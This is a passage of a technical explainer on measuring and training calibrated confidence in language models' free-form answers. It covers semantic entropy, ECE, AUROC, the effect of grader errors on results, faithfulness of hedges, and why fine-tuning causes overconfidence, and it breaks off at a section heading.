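# Training language models for calibrated uncertainty in free-form answers, and whether it helps detect hallucinations

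## What does calibrated confidence mean in free text?

A large language model's answers usually read well whether or not they are true. Calibration training tries to give each answer a confidence between 0 and 1 that matches how often such answers turn out to be right. Similarly, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain. The idea is easy to apply to a model that picks one of the options A to D. It is harder to apply to a model that answers in its own words, because the same answer can take many forms, and someone first has to decide what the confidence refers to.

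### Tokens, training and hallucination

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words; a model may split "DEEPSEEK" into D, EEP, SEE and K. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random. A setting called temperature governs the draw: at 0 the top token always wins, and at 1 the draw follows the model's probabilities unchanged. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole string s in reply to a question x:

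p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) · p(s₂ | x, s₁) · p(s₃ | x, s₁, s₂) · …

These probabilities come from pre-training. Developers run the model over a large body of text and adjust its parameters to lower the next-token loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The resulting base model continues text well but follows instructions poorly. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, turns it into an assistant. Standard fine-tuning trains on example answers with the same loss. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or automatic checkers rate highly, or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer.

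Updating billions of parameters takes a lot of computing resources, so many experiments use low-rank adapters (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weight matrices and trains only pairs of thin matrices, whose products are added to some of the originals. Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning*, used it to train less than 1% of the parameters. They also give a common explanation for why fine-tuning causes overconfidence, which is that a very large model can fit a small labelled dataset too closely, pushing its token probabilities towards 0 or 1.

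A hallucination is a fluent, plausible answer that is factually wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Some authors use the word more narrowly. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) single out "confabulations", claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer may change when the same prompt is run again. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) would reserve the word for errors stated without suitable hedging.

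Pre-training produces some of these errors even when the training text contains none. Kalai and colleagues proved a lower bound on how often a well-calibrated base model gets arbitrary facts wrong, meaning facts that follow no pattern. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Calibration therefore does not remove hallucinations, but a calibrated confidence score could help readers spot them.

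### One question, several wordings

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France, and the model gives the string "Paris" probability 0.5, "It is Paris" 0.4 and "Lyon" 0.1. If we treat a string's probability as the model's confidence, we get 0.5 for the first wording and 0.4 for the second, though both make the same claim and the model has put 0.9 on Paris in total. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compare this to adding a synonym of one of the options to a multiple-choice test. A model can reasonably split its probability between the two synonyms, which makes each look less likely to be correct than it is. Each additional token also multiplies the string's probability by a number no greater than 1, so a full, correct sentence can end up with a tiny probability.

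Adding up the probabilities of the wordings gives the probability that the model will answer "Paris", which is 0.9. We still have to test whether answers with a sum of 0.9 are right nine times out of ten.

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so about 70% of the answers given confidence 0.7 are correct. Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers. Researchers usually measure it with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which is ideally 0.

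Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of the confidence values. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 0.6 confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because its correct and incorrect answers get the same score.

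### Where the number can come from

The signals that take the least compute come from the token probabilities of a single answer. Token entropy, H = −Σ p log p over the vocabulary, measures how spread out the probabilities are at one step. It is near zero when one token has almost all the probability, and researchers typically average it over the answer. Perplexity uses only the tokens the model wrote and is the exponential of their average −log p. Its inverse is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which, unlike their product, doesn't shrink just because an answer is long.

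Both measures mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the phrasing. A model may give similar probabilities to opening with "Paris" and opening with "It", even when all its likely answers name the same city. Kapoor and colleagues took MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and removed the answer options so that models had to write their own answers. Perplexity then predicted poorly which answers were right, and it did not improve as the models did. It can still be useful elsewhere. For the pre-trained Llama-2-7B, Krishnan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.82 for perplexity on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but 0.63 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. TriviaQA's short reference answers may explain part of the difference, since they leave less room for variation in wording.

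Predictive entropy measures uncertainty over whole answers rather than individual tokens. Researchers estimate it by sampling several answers to the same question and averaging their −log p, which shows how widely the model spreads its probability over strings. Long answers raise this average, so some researchers divide by length. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this correction assumes long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones. Even with this correction, predictive entropy counts "Paris" and "It is Paris" as different answers.

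Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to remove this flaw. Their method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of its wordings. A smaller language model, trained to recognise implication, groups two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. In checks against 300 hand-labelled cases each, it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. In the example above, the entropy is 0.94 over strings and 0.33 over meanings (with natural logarithms).

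Farquhar and colleagues added a variant that needs only the text of the answers, because GPT-4 did not then expose its probabilities. It replaces the probability of each meaning by its share of the samples. Take five samples: "Paris", "Paris", "It is Paris", "The capital is Paris" and "Lyon". They form two groups, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so

semantic entropy = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50.

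Counting each wording separately would give an entropy of 1.33, close to the maximum of 1.61 for five different strings. If all five samples meant Paris, semantic entropy would be 0. If they split three to two between two meanings, it would be 0.67.

Entropy rises with uncertainty and can exceed 1, so it must be converted into a confidence score. One conversion uses the share of samples in the largest group, here 0.8. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses exp(−semantic entropy), which gives 0.61 for the same five samples. At most one of these scores can match the frequency of right answers, but with two groups they rank questions in the same order. The choice of conversion therefore affects calibration much more than discrimination, and an ECE is hard to interpret without knowing which conversion was used.

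Semantic entropy detected wrong answers well in its early tests. Kuhn and colleagues found that ten samples contained an average of 3.89 distinct meanings for trivia questions the model got wrong, and 1.89 for those it got right. Farquhar and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. However, when Kapoor and colleagues used the probability of a meaning group as confidence, they found good calibration but very weak discrimination.

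Semantic entropy can flag a correct answer if the samples are grouped incorrectly. In one case from Farquhar and colleagues, some samples dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, and the procedure counted these as different meanings. The method also needs several samples for each question (ten in their main experiments). Most importantly, it cannot catch an error that the model repeats every time, so semantic entropy would again have been 0 if all five samples had been "Lyon".

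Another signal is stated confidence, which is whatever the model writes about its own certainty, as a number or in words such as "probably". It is the only one of these signals that an ordinary user sees. A related method, P(True), shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and measures the probability of the token "True" relative to "False". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a stated number depends on both the model's internal uncertainty and how well the model puts it into words. A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Stated numbers can also be unstable. Yu and colleagues found that a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with reinforcement learning to report its confidence gave different numbers for responses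 with the same answer.

The last source is the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. Given a set of graded answers, one can train a small classifier (a probe) on these activations to predict whether an answer is right. Kapoor and colleagues fed the last layer's activations to a small neural network and left the language model unchanged. This probe beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions, but good results on open-ended questions required training the language model too. Farquhar and colleagues tested a simpler probe, which reached a mean AUROC of 0.687 and did worse when the training questions came from a different dataset.

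### How calibrated are models before any special training?

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that nearly all the base models they tested were well calibrated when answering directly, in a word or in a sentence, even though such models are trained only to predict tokens. Small models did about as well as large ones. The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using four sets of open-ended questions: trivia, hard factual questions, school mathematics and mostly competition-level mathematics. For each question, they drew 50 answers at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. They used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence and scored that group's answer as right or wrong.

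Their explanation is based on the next-token loss. If a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning for each question in some class, but that meaning is right for only 60% of them, shifting some probability away from all wordings of that meaning would lower the loss. Pre-training is meant to reduce this loss, so a well-trained base model should already have made this adjustment. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument with a simpler adjustment, which rescales the probabilities of all outputs whose probability is above a threshold.

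The model writes one token at a time, so to make the shift it must adjust its first token according to the answer it is likely to reach. The mechanism therefore works only if the model can predict the spread of its own answers from the question alone. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5 models to output that spread directly for school mathematics problems. Where the adapters predicted the spread well, the underlying models were also better calibrated.

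The same reasoning predicts that a model will be poorly calibrated when it works through a problem in writing before it answers, because the outcome is then hard to foresee. On mathematics, base models that reasoned first were indeed miscalibrated, but they were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even though many samples gave other answers. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that, in models trained to reason, the reliability of confidence also depends on the position within the chain of reasoning.

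Parts of this theory remain conjecture. The equivalence has a full proof, but the claims that pre-training finds every easy improvement and that predictable answers imply easy improvements have been proved only in weaker forms. Nakkiran and colleagues also expect exceptions, such as TruthfulQA, whose questions about common misconceptions differ too much from the pre-training text for the argument to apply.

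Training after pretraining often makes calibration worse. In the same experiments, many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. The base Mistral-7B and a version with standard fine-tuning were both better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO. This fits the theory, because DPO replaces the next-token loss that standard fine-tuning keeps.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the change on 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which cover many obscure subjects. They defined confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Each cell below gives the value for the base model first, then for its instruction-tuned counterpart.

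| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 |

Part of the rise in ECE comes from lower accuracy. The tuned models were roughly 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate here, which widens the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence doesn't change. The prompts also differed, because the tuned models answered in a chat format. When Huang and colleagues removed that format in three model pairs, the tuned models still made between 4 and 14 times as many high-confidence errors as the base models.

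Lower accuracy cannot fully explain the worse calibration of tuned models either. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of six open models on multiple-choice MMLU. With tuning, accuracy rose by 3.7 points on average, but ECE also rose by 13.1 points, and the chat format added another 2.7. Asking the tuned models for their confidence did not help. They were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

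Post-training damages calibration more in some cases than in others. Yu and colleagues further trained three models with reinforcement learning on 10,000 questions, rewarding correct answers but not calibration. Average ECE on four sets of open-ended questions hardly changed, going from 0.173 to 0.186 for the Llama model, from 0.201 to 0.206 for Mistral, and from 0.259 to 0.258 for Qwen. These were short runs on models that were already somewhat miscalibrated, so they are weak evidence about full-scale post-training, but they suggest that rewarding correctness does not necessarily ruin calibration quickly.

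For hallucination detection, the worst errors are those a model makes confidently and repeats when asked again. Huang and colleagues took questions that a tuned model had answered wrongly with at least 0.95 confidence and sampled ten new answers to each. In 68.4% of these cases, the model kept returning the same false answer. In that context, they report an AUROC for semantic entropy of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on tuned ones. The 0.51 does not represent tuned models in general, because Farquhar and colleagues reported 0.790 for chat and instruction-tuned models on ordinary mixtures of questions. Semantic entropy seems to detect many errors but miss the ones a model keeps repeating, and post-training makes those more common.

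Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models of modest size. OpenAI's GPT-4 report does include calibration plots for multiple-choice questions, which show that the pre-trained model was well calibrated and that its calibration clearly worsened after reinforcement learning. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine more recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

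## How is calibration measured in free text?

A program can check multiple-choice answers against an answer key, but free-form answers need a grader. If the grader misjudges answers, the calibration score will be wrong too. People are the most reliable graders, but they are slow and expensive. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that only six used human grading. In 26 papers, another language model judged the answers, while 19 papers measured word overlap with a reference answer and 14 looked for an exact or near-exact match (some used several methods). Of the 61 papers with automatic grading, only 14 compared it with human judgement.

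### Deciding whether an answer is right

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference, so it rejects "It is Paris" when the reference is "Paris", as well as any answer containing "probably". *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) studies models that hedge, so it accepts any answer that contains a reference answer. However, an answer that lists several candidates can pass this looser test.

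Word overlap can count an answer as right even if it doesn't match the reference exactly. The most common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, allowing gaps. Dividing the sequence's length by the number of words in the answer gives the precision P, and dividing it by the number in the reference gives the recall R. The score is usually their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), and an answer counts as right if it scores above some threshold, often 0.3.

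Suppose the reference is "Paris". "It is Paris" scores 0.5 and passes. "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 and fails because only one of its six words matches. If the reference is "1 October 1998", the wrong answer "1 October 1989" scores 0.67 and passes.

Krishnan and colleagues used a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3, citing earlier evidence that it agrees closely with human grading on CoQA and TriviaQA. This threshold is much more lenient than exact match. Their Llama-2-13B model with standard fine-tuning scored 59% on TriviaQA by exact match and 70% by ROUGE-L. Ilia and Aziz compared graders with human labels on TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B. ROUGE-L was among the best graders with a threshold of 0.1, but in the middle with 0.3. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found that the best threshold depends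 on the task and on how wordy the answers are.

A judge model takes the question, a reference answer and the answer being graded, and labels that answer right or wrong. Santilli and colleagues had four people rate each of 450 answers, and judge models agreed with them better than word overlap or embedding similarity did. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), GPT-4o-mini had an agreement score of 0.72 with human graders on 200 answers, compared with 0.14 for ROUGE-L. That gap is probably larger than usual, because the sample was chosen to include many answers on which GPT-4o-mini and ROUGE-L conflicted.

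Two judges can be equally accurate and still err in opposite directions. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial models, compared a DeepSeek judge with Claude Sonnet 5. Each agreed with a human on 90 to 91% of answers, but DeepSeek tended to reject answers that the human accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers that the human rejected. Switching from DeepSeek to Claude raised the models' scores by 4 to 15 points, though the study's conclusions about which data to use for compression held under either judge. Verdicts can also change when the same judge is run again, as 5.5% did in *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), which covers questions about medical images.

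Judging a response is harder without a reference answer. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested how well gpt-6-sol could spot factual contradictions from its own knowledge. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on responses with and without the error, was 82%. When checking responses against a supplied source, gpt-6-sol and a far cheaper model, pplx, both scored about 83%. But gpt-6-sol missed 6% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 29% of the responses without them, while pplx missed 32% and wrongly flagged 3%.

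A longer text can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, so one can split it into claims and grade each separately. "Barack Obama is an American politician. I think he was born in 1961" contains two claims, and only the second is hedged. Another language model usually does the splitting, and it may drop a claim or remove context that a claim needs. The comparisons with human graders by Santilli and colleagues and by Ilia and Aziz cover only short answers, so they don't measure these errors. Krishnan and colleagues instead compared whole biographies with ones GPT-4 wrote about the same people, which rewards resemblance to GPT-4, including any mistakes it made.

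### From grades to scores

Once every answer is graded, the scores are simple to compute. Let cᵢ be the confidence in answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

For ECE, one sorts N answers into bins of similar confidence. If bin b holds n_b answers, with accuracy acc_b and average confidence conf_b, then

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 40 of the answers a confidence of 0.9, and 30 of those are right. It gives the other 60 a confidence of 0.6, and 36 of those are right. The first bin has an accuracy of 0.75, which is 0.15 below its confidence, and the second has an accuracy of 0.6, which matches its confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the answers, or 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.06.

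The Brier score needs no bins:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

A lower score is better. The score can be split into three terms: one for calibration, one for discrimination, and one for how unpredictable the outcomes are.

AUROC compares pairs. If i is a randomly chosen right answer and j a randomly chosen wrong one,

AUROC = P(cᵢ > cⱼ) + ½ P(cᵢ = cⱼ).

The area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC) describes a system that declines to answer when confidence is low. Rank the answers from most to least confident, and let acc(k) be the accuracy of the top k. Then

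AUARC = (1/N) Σ acc(k), for k from 1 to N.

The table gives all four scores for the 100 answers. The middle column shows the scores if the grader wrongly rejects seven correct answers, three at confidence 0.9 and four at 0.6. The last column shows the scores for a model that gives the same answers but with a confidence of 0.66 in each.

| Score | Correct grades | Seven right answers rejected | Always 0.66 |
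|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% | 59% | 66% |
| ECE | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| AUARC | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

A slightly too strict grader doubles the ECE here but barely changes AUROC. If the model were underconfident, the same strictness could make its calibration look better than it is. The constant model has a perfect ECE and a slightly better Brier score, although its confidence can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

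AUARC depends heavily on accuracy, so it can rise even when a confidence signal gets worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Standard fine-tuning on CoQA raised the accuracy of Krishnan and colleagues' Llama-2-7B from 84% to 93%. The AUROC of its semantic entropy fell from 0.75 to 0.69, but its AUARC rose from 0.94 to 0.95 because the model gave fewer wrong answers.

Some researchers plot the error rate instead of the accuracy, which gives a risk-coverage curve. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, add a test called target calibration error. They choose a tolerable error rate, such as 10%, find the confidence threshold that achieves it on one set of questions, and measure the error rate at that threshold on another. The score is the average gap between the target and measured error rates, over targets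 from 5% to 30%. They prefer it to ECE because someone deploying a model usually cares about a particular error rate, whereas ECE averages over the whole range of confidence.

### When grading errors change the ranking

If the grader's mistakes have nothing to do with the confidence score, they pull AUROC towards 0.5. Let a be the share of accepted answers that really are right, and b the share of rejected answers that really are wrong. The formula derived by Santilli and colleagues then simplifies to

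measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(a + b − 1).

With a and b both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure when 10% of grades are flipped at random. Its simpler formula applies to a test on which half the answers are right. If 80% are right, the same rate of flipping lowers 0.80 to about 0.70. In each case, the gap between AUROC and 0.5 shrinks by the same factor for every confidence method, so the best method should still rank first given enough questions.

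Grading mistakes that correlate with the confidence score are worse than those that don't, because they can change which method ranks first. The best-documented cause is answer length. ROUGE-L gives long answers lower scores, and a string's probability also falls as it gets longer, so low probability can seem to predict wrong answers when it only predicts long ones. Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence methods with seven graders. Answer length alone did about as well as real uncertainty methods when the grader used word overlap or embeddings, but came last when a model judged the answers.

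*The Illusion of Progress* measured how much the method of grading answers can affect results. For Mistral-7B on questions taken from Google searches, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.85 when answers were graded by ROUGE-L and 0.58 when they were graded by a judge model. (The paper calls this a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower number; relative to the higher number, the drop is 31%.) Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.84 to 0.73, and for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA its AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.83. Adding five example answers to the prompt shrank most of the gaps, probably because the models then wrote answers closer in form to the reference answers.

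Krishnan and colleagues graded answers with ROUGE-L, which may reject correct answers for being too long. This should have little effect on comparisons between two fine-tuned models, since fine-tuning teaches both the format of the reference answers. Comparisons with the original pre-trained model are less trustworthy because it has not learned that format.

Even good automatic graders can hide real differences between confidence methods. Ilia and Aziz ranked seven methods using human grades, then using automatic ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, stated confidence ranked first under human grading, with an AUROC of 0.92. Under the better automatic graders, its AUROC fell by 0.11 on average, while that of semantic entropy, which had ranked fourth at 0.76, fell by only 0.03. Weak graders inflated the scores of some of the worst methods. Each combination of model and dataset had only about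 100 graded answers, so individual figures are rough, but automatic grading put the best methods at a disadvantage in most combinations.

Researchers can also pick a grader that favours their method, deliberately or not. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that perplexity ranked in the top three in 12.5% of their tests when they averaged over several judges, and in 44% when they chose the grader most favourable to it. They recommend computing AUROC separately for each judge and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the spread of the estimates. For tasks such as code or mathematics, a program can often check the answer exactly, which avoids the problem.

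Another remedy is to have people grade a small sample and correct for the judge's errors. If the judge accepts a share s of right answers and rejects a share t of wrong ones, the true accuracy is

(judged accuracy + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 95% of wrong ones, a measured accuracy of 70% implies a true accuracy of about 76%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that correcting for these rates fails if the judge behaves differently on the test than on the sample used to estimate them, for instance because the answers differ in length or style. Correcting an expected calibration error (ECE) is harder still, since both rates would have to be known for each confidence bin, and judges may well be more lenient towards confident-sounding answers.

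### Turning entropy into a probability

One cannot compute ECE from raw entropy. An entropy of 0.5 does not mean that the answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the same value can go with different accuracies in different models. Apart from fixed conversions such as the largest group's share of the samples and exp(−semantic entropy), one can fit a curve to graded answers, usually by logistic regression:

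confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βH))),

where H is the entropy and β normally comes out negative. Ilia and Aziz used a version of this to put their seven methods on the same scale.

A fitted curve can make a poorly calibrated signal look well calibrated, at least on questions like those used for fitting. The resulting ECE measures the model and the curve together. To compare two training methods fairly, researchers would either apply the same conversion to both or fit a curve to each and test both on questions not used for fitting.

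No conversion from semantic entropy to confidence can separate answers with the same entropy. Phillips and colleagues found that many of Qwen3-4B's TriviaQA answers had a semantic entropy of almost exactly zero, including both correct ones and hallucinations. If 85% of these answers were right, the best possible conversion would give each a confidence of 0.85. These scores would be well calibrated but wouldn't help identify the 15% that were wrong.

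For tasks with open answers, *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) uses a variant of P(True) rather than entropy. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, and the paper computes it as P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). This score lies between 0 and 1, but it still needs testing for calibration like any other confidence score.

Krishnan and colleagues report ECE and the Spearman rank correlation between uncertainty and text quality, measured by ROUGE-L. They chose the correlation because generated answers vary in length. It is −1 if quality always falls as uncertainty rises. It can be computed from raw entropy, without a cut-off between right and wrong answers, and it gives partial credit to partly correct ones.

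They call this calibration analysis, but a rank correlation measures something closer to discrimination. Halving every confidence score would ruin good calibration but leave the correlation unchanged. The correlation also inherits ROUGE-L's length bias.

### Choices that move the numbers

Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose 50 answers have confidence 0.9 and 80% are right, and 50 have confidence 0.6 and 70% are right. With two bins, the ECE is 0.10. With one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the ECE is 0. Bins with very few answers can show errors that are due to chance. If ten answers each have a 50% chance of being right, their accuracy will differ from 0.5 by 0.12 on average. Liu and colleagues used ten bins of equal width, and Xie and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers. Krishnan and colleagues don't report how many bins or which confidence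 score they used to compute ECE, so their values are hard to compare with those from other papers.

With five samples, the largest group's share can only be a multiple of 0.2. It is also too high on average. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the larger group will average 69% of the samples when there are five and 56% when there are fifty. Taking few samples can therefore make a calibrated model look overconfident.

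Lower sampling temperatures make a model's answers more alike. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, sampling at temperature 0.3 changes these to 0.94 and 0.06. Krishnan and colleagues drew five samples at temperature 0.3. They chose it because it gave good text and a high AUROC on one pre-trained model. Ilia and Aziz drew ten samples at temperature 1. Both approaches are reasonable for ranking answers, but the resulting entropies are not comparable.

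**Overall accuracy.** A model that is always certain has an ECE equal to its error rate, so easy questions make it look calibrated. Xie and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B follow this pattern:

| Task | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 92% | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA with a supporting passage | 73% | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| TriviaQA without one | 54% | 0.26 | 0.83 |

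Calibration looks best on the mathematics problems, where the model's confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones least well. When training improves both accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), some of the improvement in ECE may come from the model making fewer errors.

A single confidence score for a long answer is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to the whole text being right or to the average claim. If a text makes ten independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, a confidence of 0.9 in each claim is calibrated, but the chance that the whole text is free of errors is only 35%. Averaging over claims also gives long answers more weight than short ones, unless one averages within each answer first.

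### Faithfulness

Calibration compares confidence with the truth. Faithfulness compares what a model writes with how consistently it gives the same answer. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define it for a response with n claims as

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |decisiveness − consistency|.

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim, judging only by its wording. Consistency is estimated as the share of 20 additional sampled answers that do not contradict the claim. A judge model (Gemini Ultra) scores both, and its consistency scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those based on the researchers' own labels. Eikema and colleagues link words to numbers using studies of how people interpret them, so that "likely" covers 0.55 to 0.70 and "very likely" covers 0.80 to 0.90. The same mapping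 could be used to compute an expected calibration error (ECE) for hedges.

Suppose a model names Lyon as the capital of France in all 20 samples and writes "It is certainly Lyon". Its faithfulness is 1 because the certainty it expresses matches the consistency of its answers. A faithful model is also calibrated only if its consistency matches its accuracy, and the two don't match when post-trained models confidently repeat an error.

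A model that is nearly always consistent can get a high average faithfulness score by never hedging. Yona and colleagues correct for this by sorting responses into ten bins by consistency, averaging faithfulness within each bin, and then averaging the bins. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5, because its faithfulness in each bin equals its consistency. Without special instructions, the Gemini and GPT models they tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking for hedges raised the best score to 0.70, but the hedges were only weakly related to consistency. *MetaFaith* (2025) found scores near or below 0.5 without such prompts, and gains of up to 0.2 with them. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues say current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

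A model whose wording is unrelated to its consistency can score above 0.5 on cMFG, although 0.5 is treated as the score of any such model. By the formula, a model that makes every claim sound 50% likely would score about 0.75, since its decisiveness would differ from its consistency by only 0.25 on average. A model could therefore raise its cMFG from 0.5 to 0.7 by hedging everything, without learning which of its answers are uncertain.

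## Can a change to the next-token loss calibrate a model?

The ordinary next-token loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities are the true ones. Suppose that in some context the next token is "Paris" 70% of the time and "Lyon" 30% of the time. If a model gives "Paris" probability p, its expected loss is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

The expected loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.61 at p = 0.7 and 0.76 at p = 0.9, and its minimum is at exactly 0.7. With a full vocabulary, the expected loss is also lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the data. Xie and colleagues write it as a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model, which measures mismatch and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

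No real model reaches that minimum, but a model can be calibrated without reaching it. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved that a model is close to calibrated if no smooth adjustment of its outputs would lower its loss by much. They also proved the converse, that no such adjustment can lower the loss of a nearly calibrated model by much. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument about base models has the same form.

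### Why fine-tuning still produces overconfidence

These results concern the loss on new text from the same source. Training lowers the loss on the training set, and when that set is small, the two losses can diverge. For example, a training set might have a few thousand questions with one reference answer each. "Paris" follows its question every time in that set, so the training loss keeps falling until p, the probability the model gives "Paris", reaches 1, even if the model would answer only 60% of similar new questions correctly.

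Training on questions the model can already answer seems to make this worse. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on equally large sets of multiple-choice science questions and found that calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose. When the model trained only on known questions, its test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising until it averaged above 85% on both right and wrong answers. When it trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. Its confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.85 after 600 steps compared with 0.77 for known questions. But leaving out known questions doesn't reliably improve calibration. Removing a quarter of them improved it on one dataset and worsened it on another.

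Fine-tuning with the ordinary next-token loss can produce a well-calibrated model. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) trained models to predict users' next "like" on Luxembourgish data, and the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter model fell to 0.0056. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 0.0087. The task may partly explain these results. People's likes are hard to predict, so similar contexts probably lead to different outcomes in the training data, and the loss then favours intermediate probabilities. A trivia dataset with one fixed answer per question lacks this variation.

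### How the UA-CLM loss works

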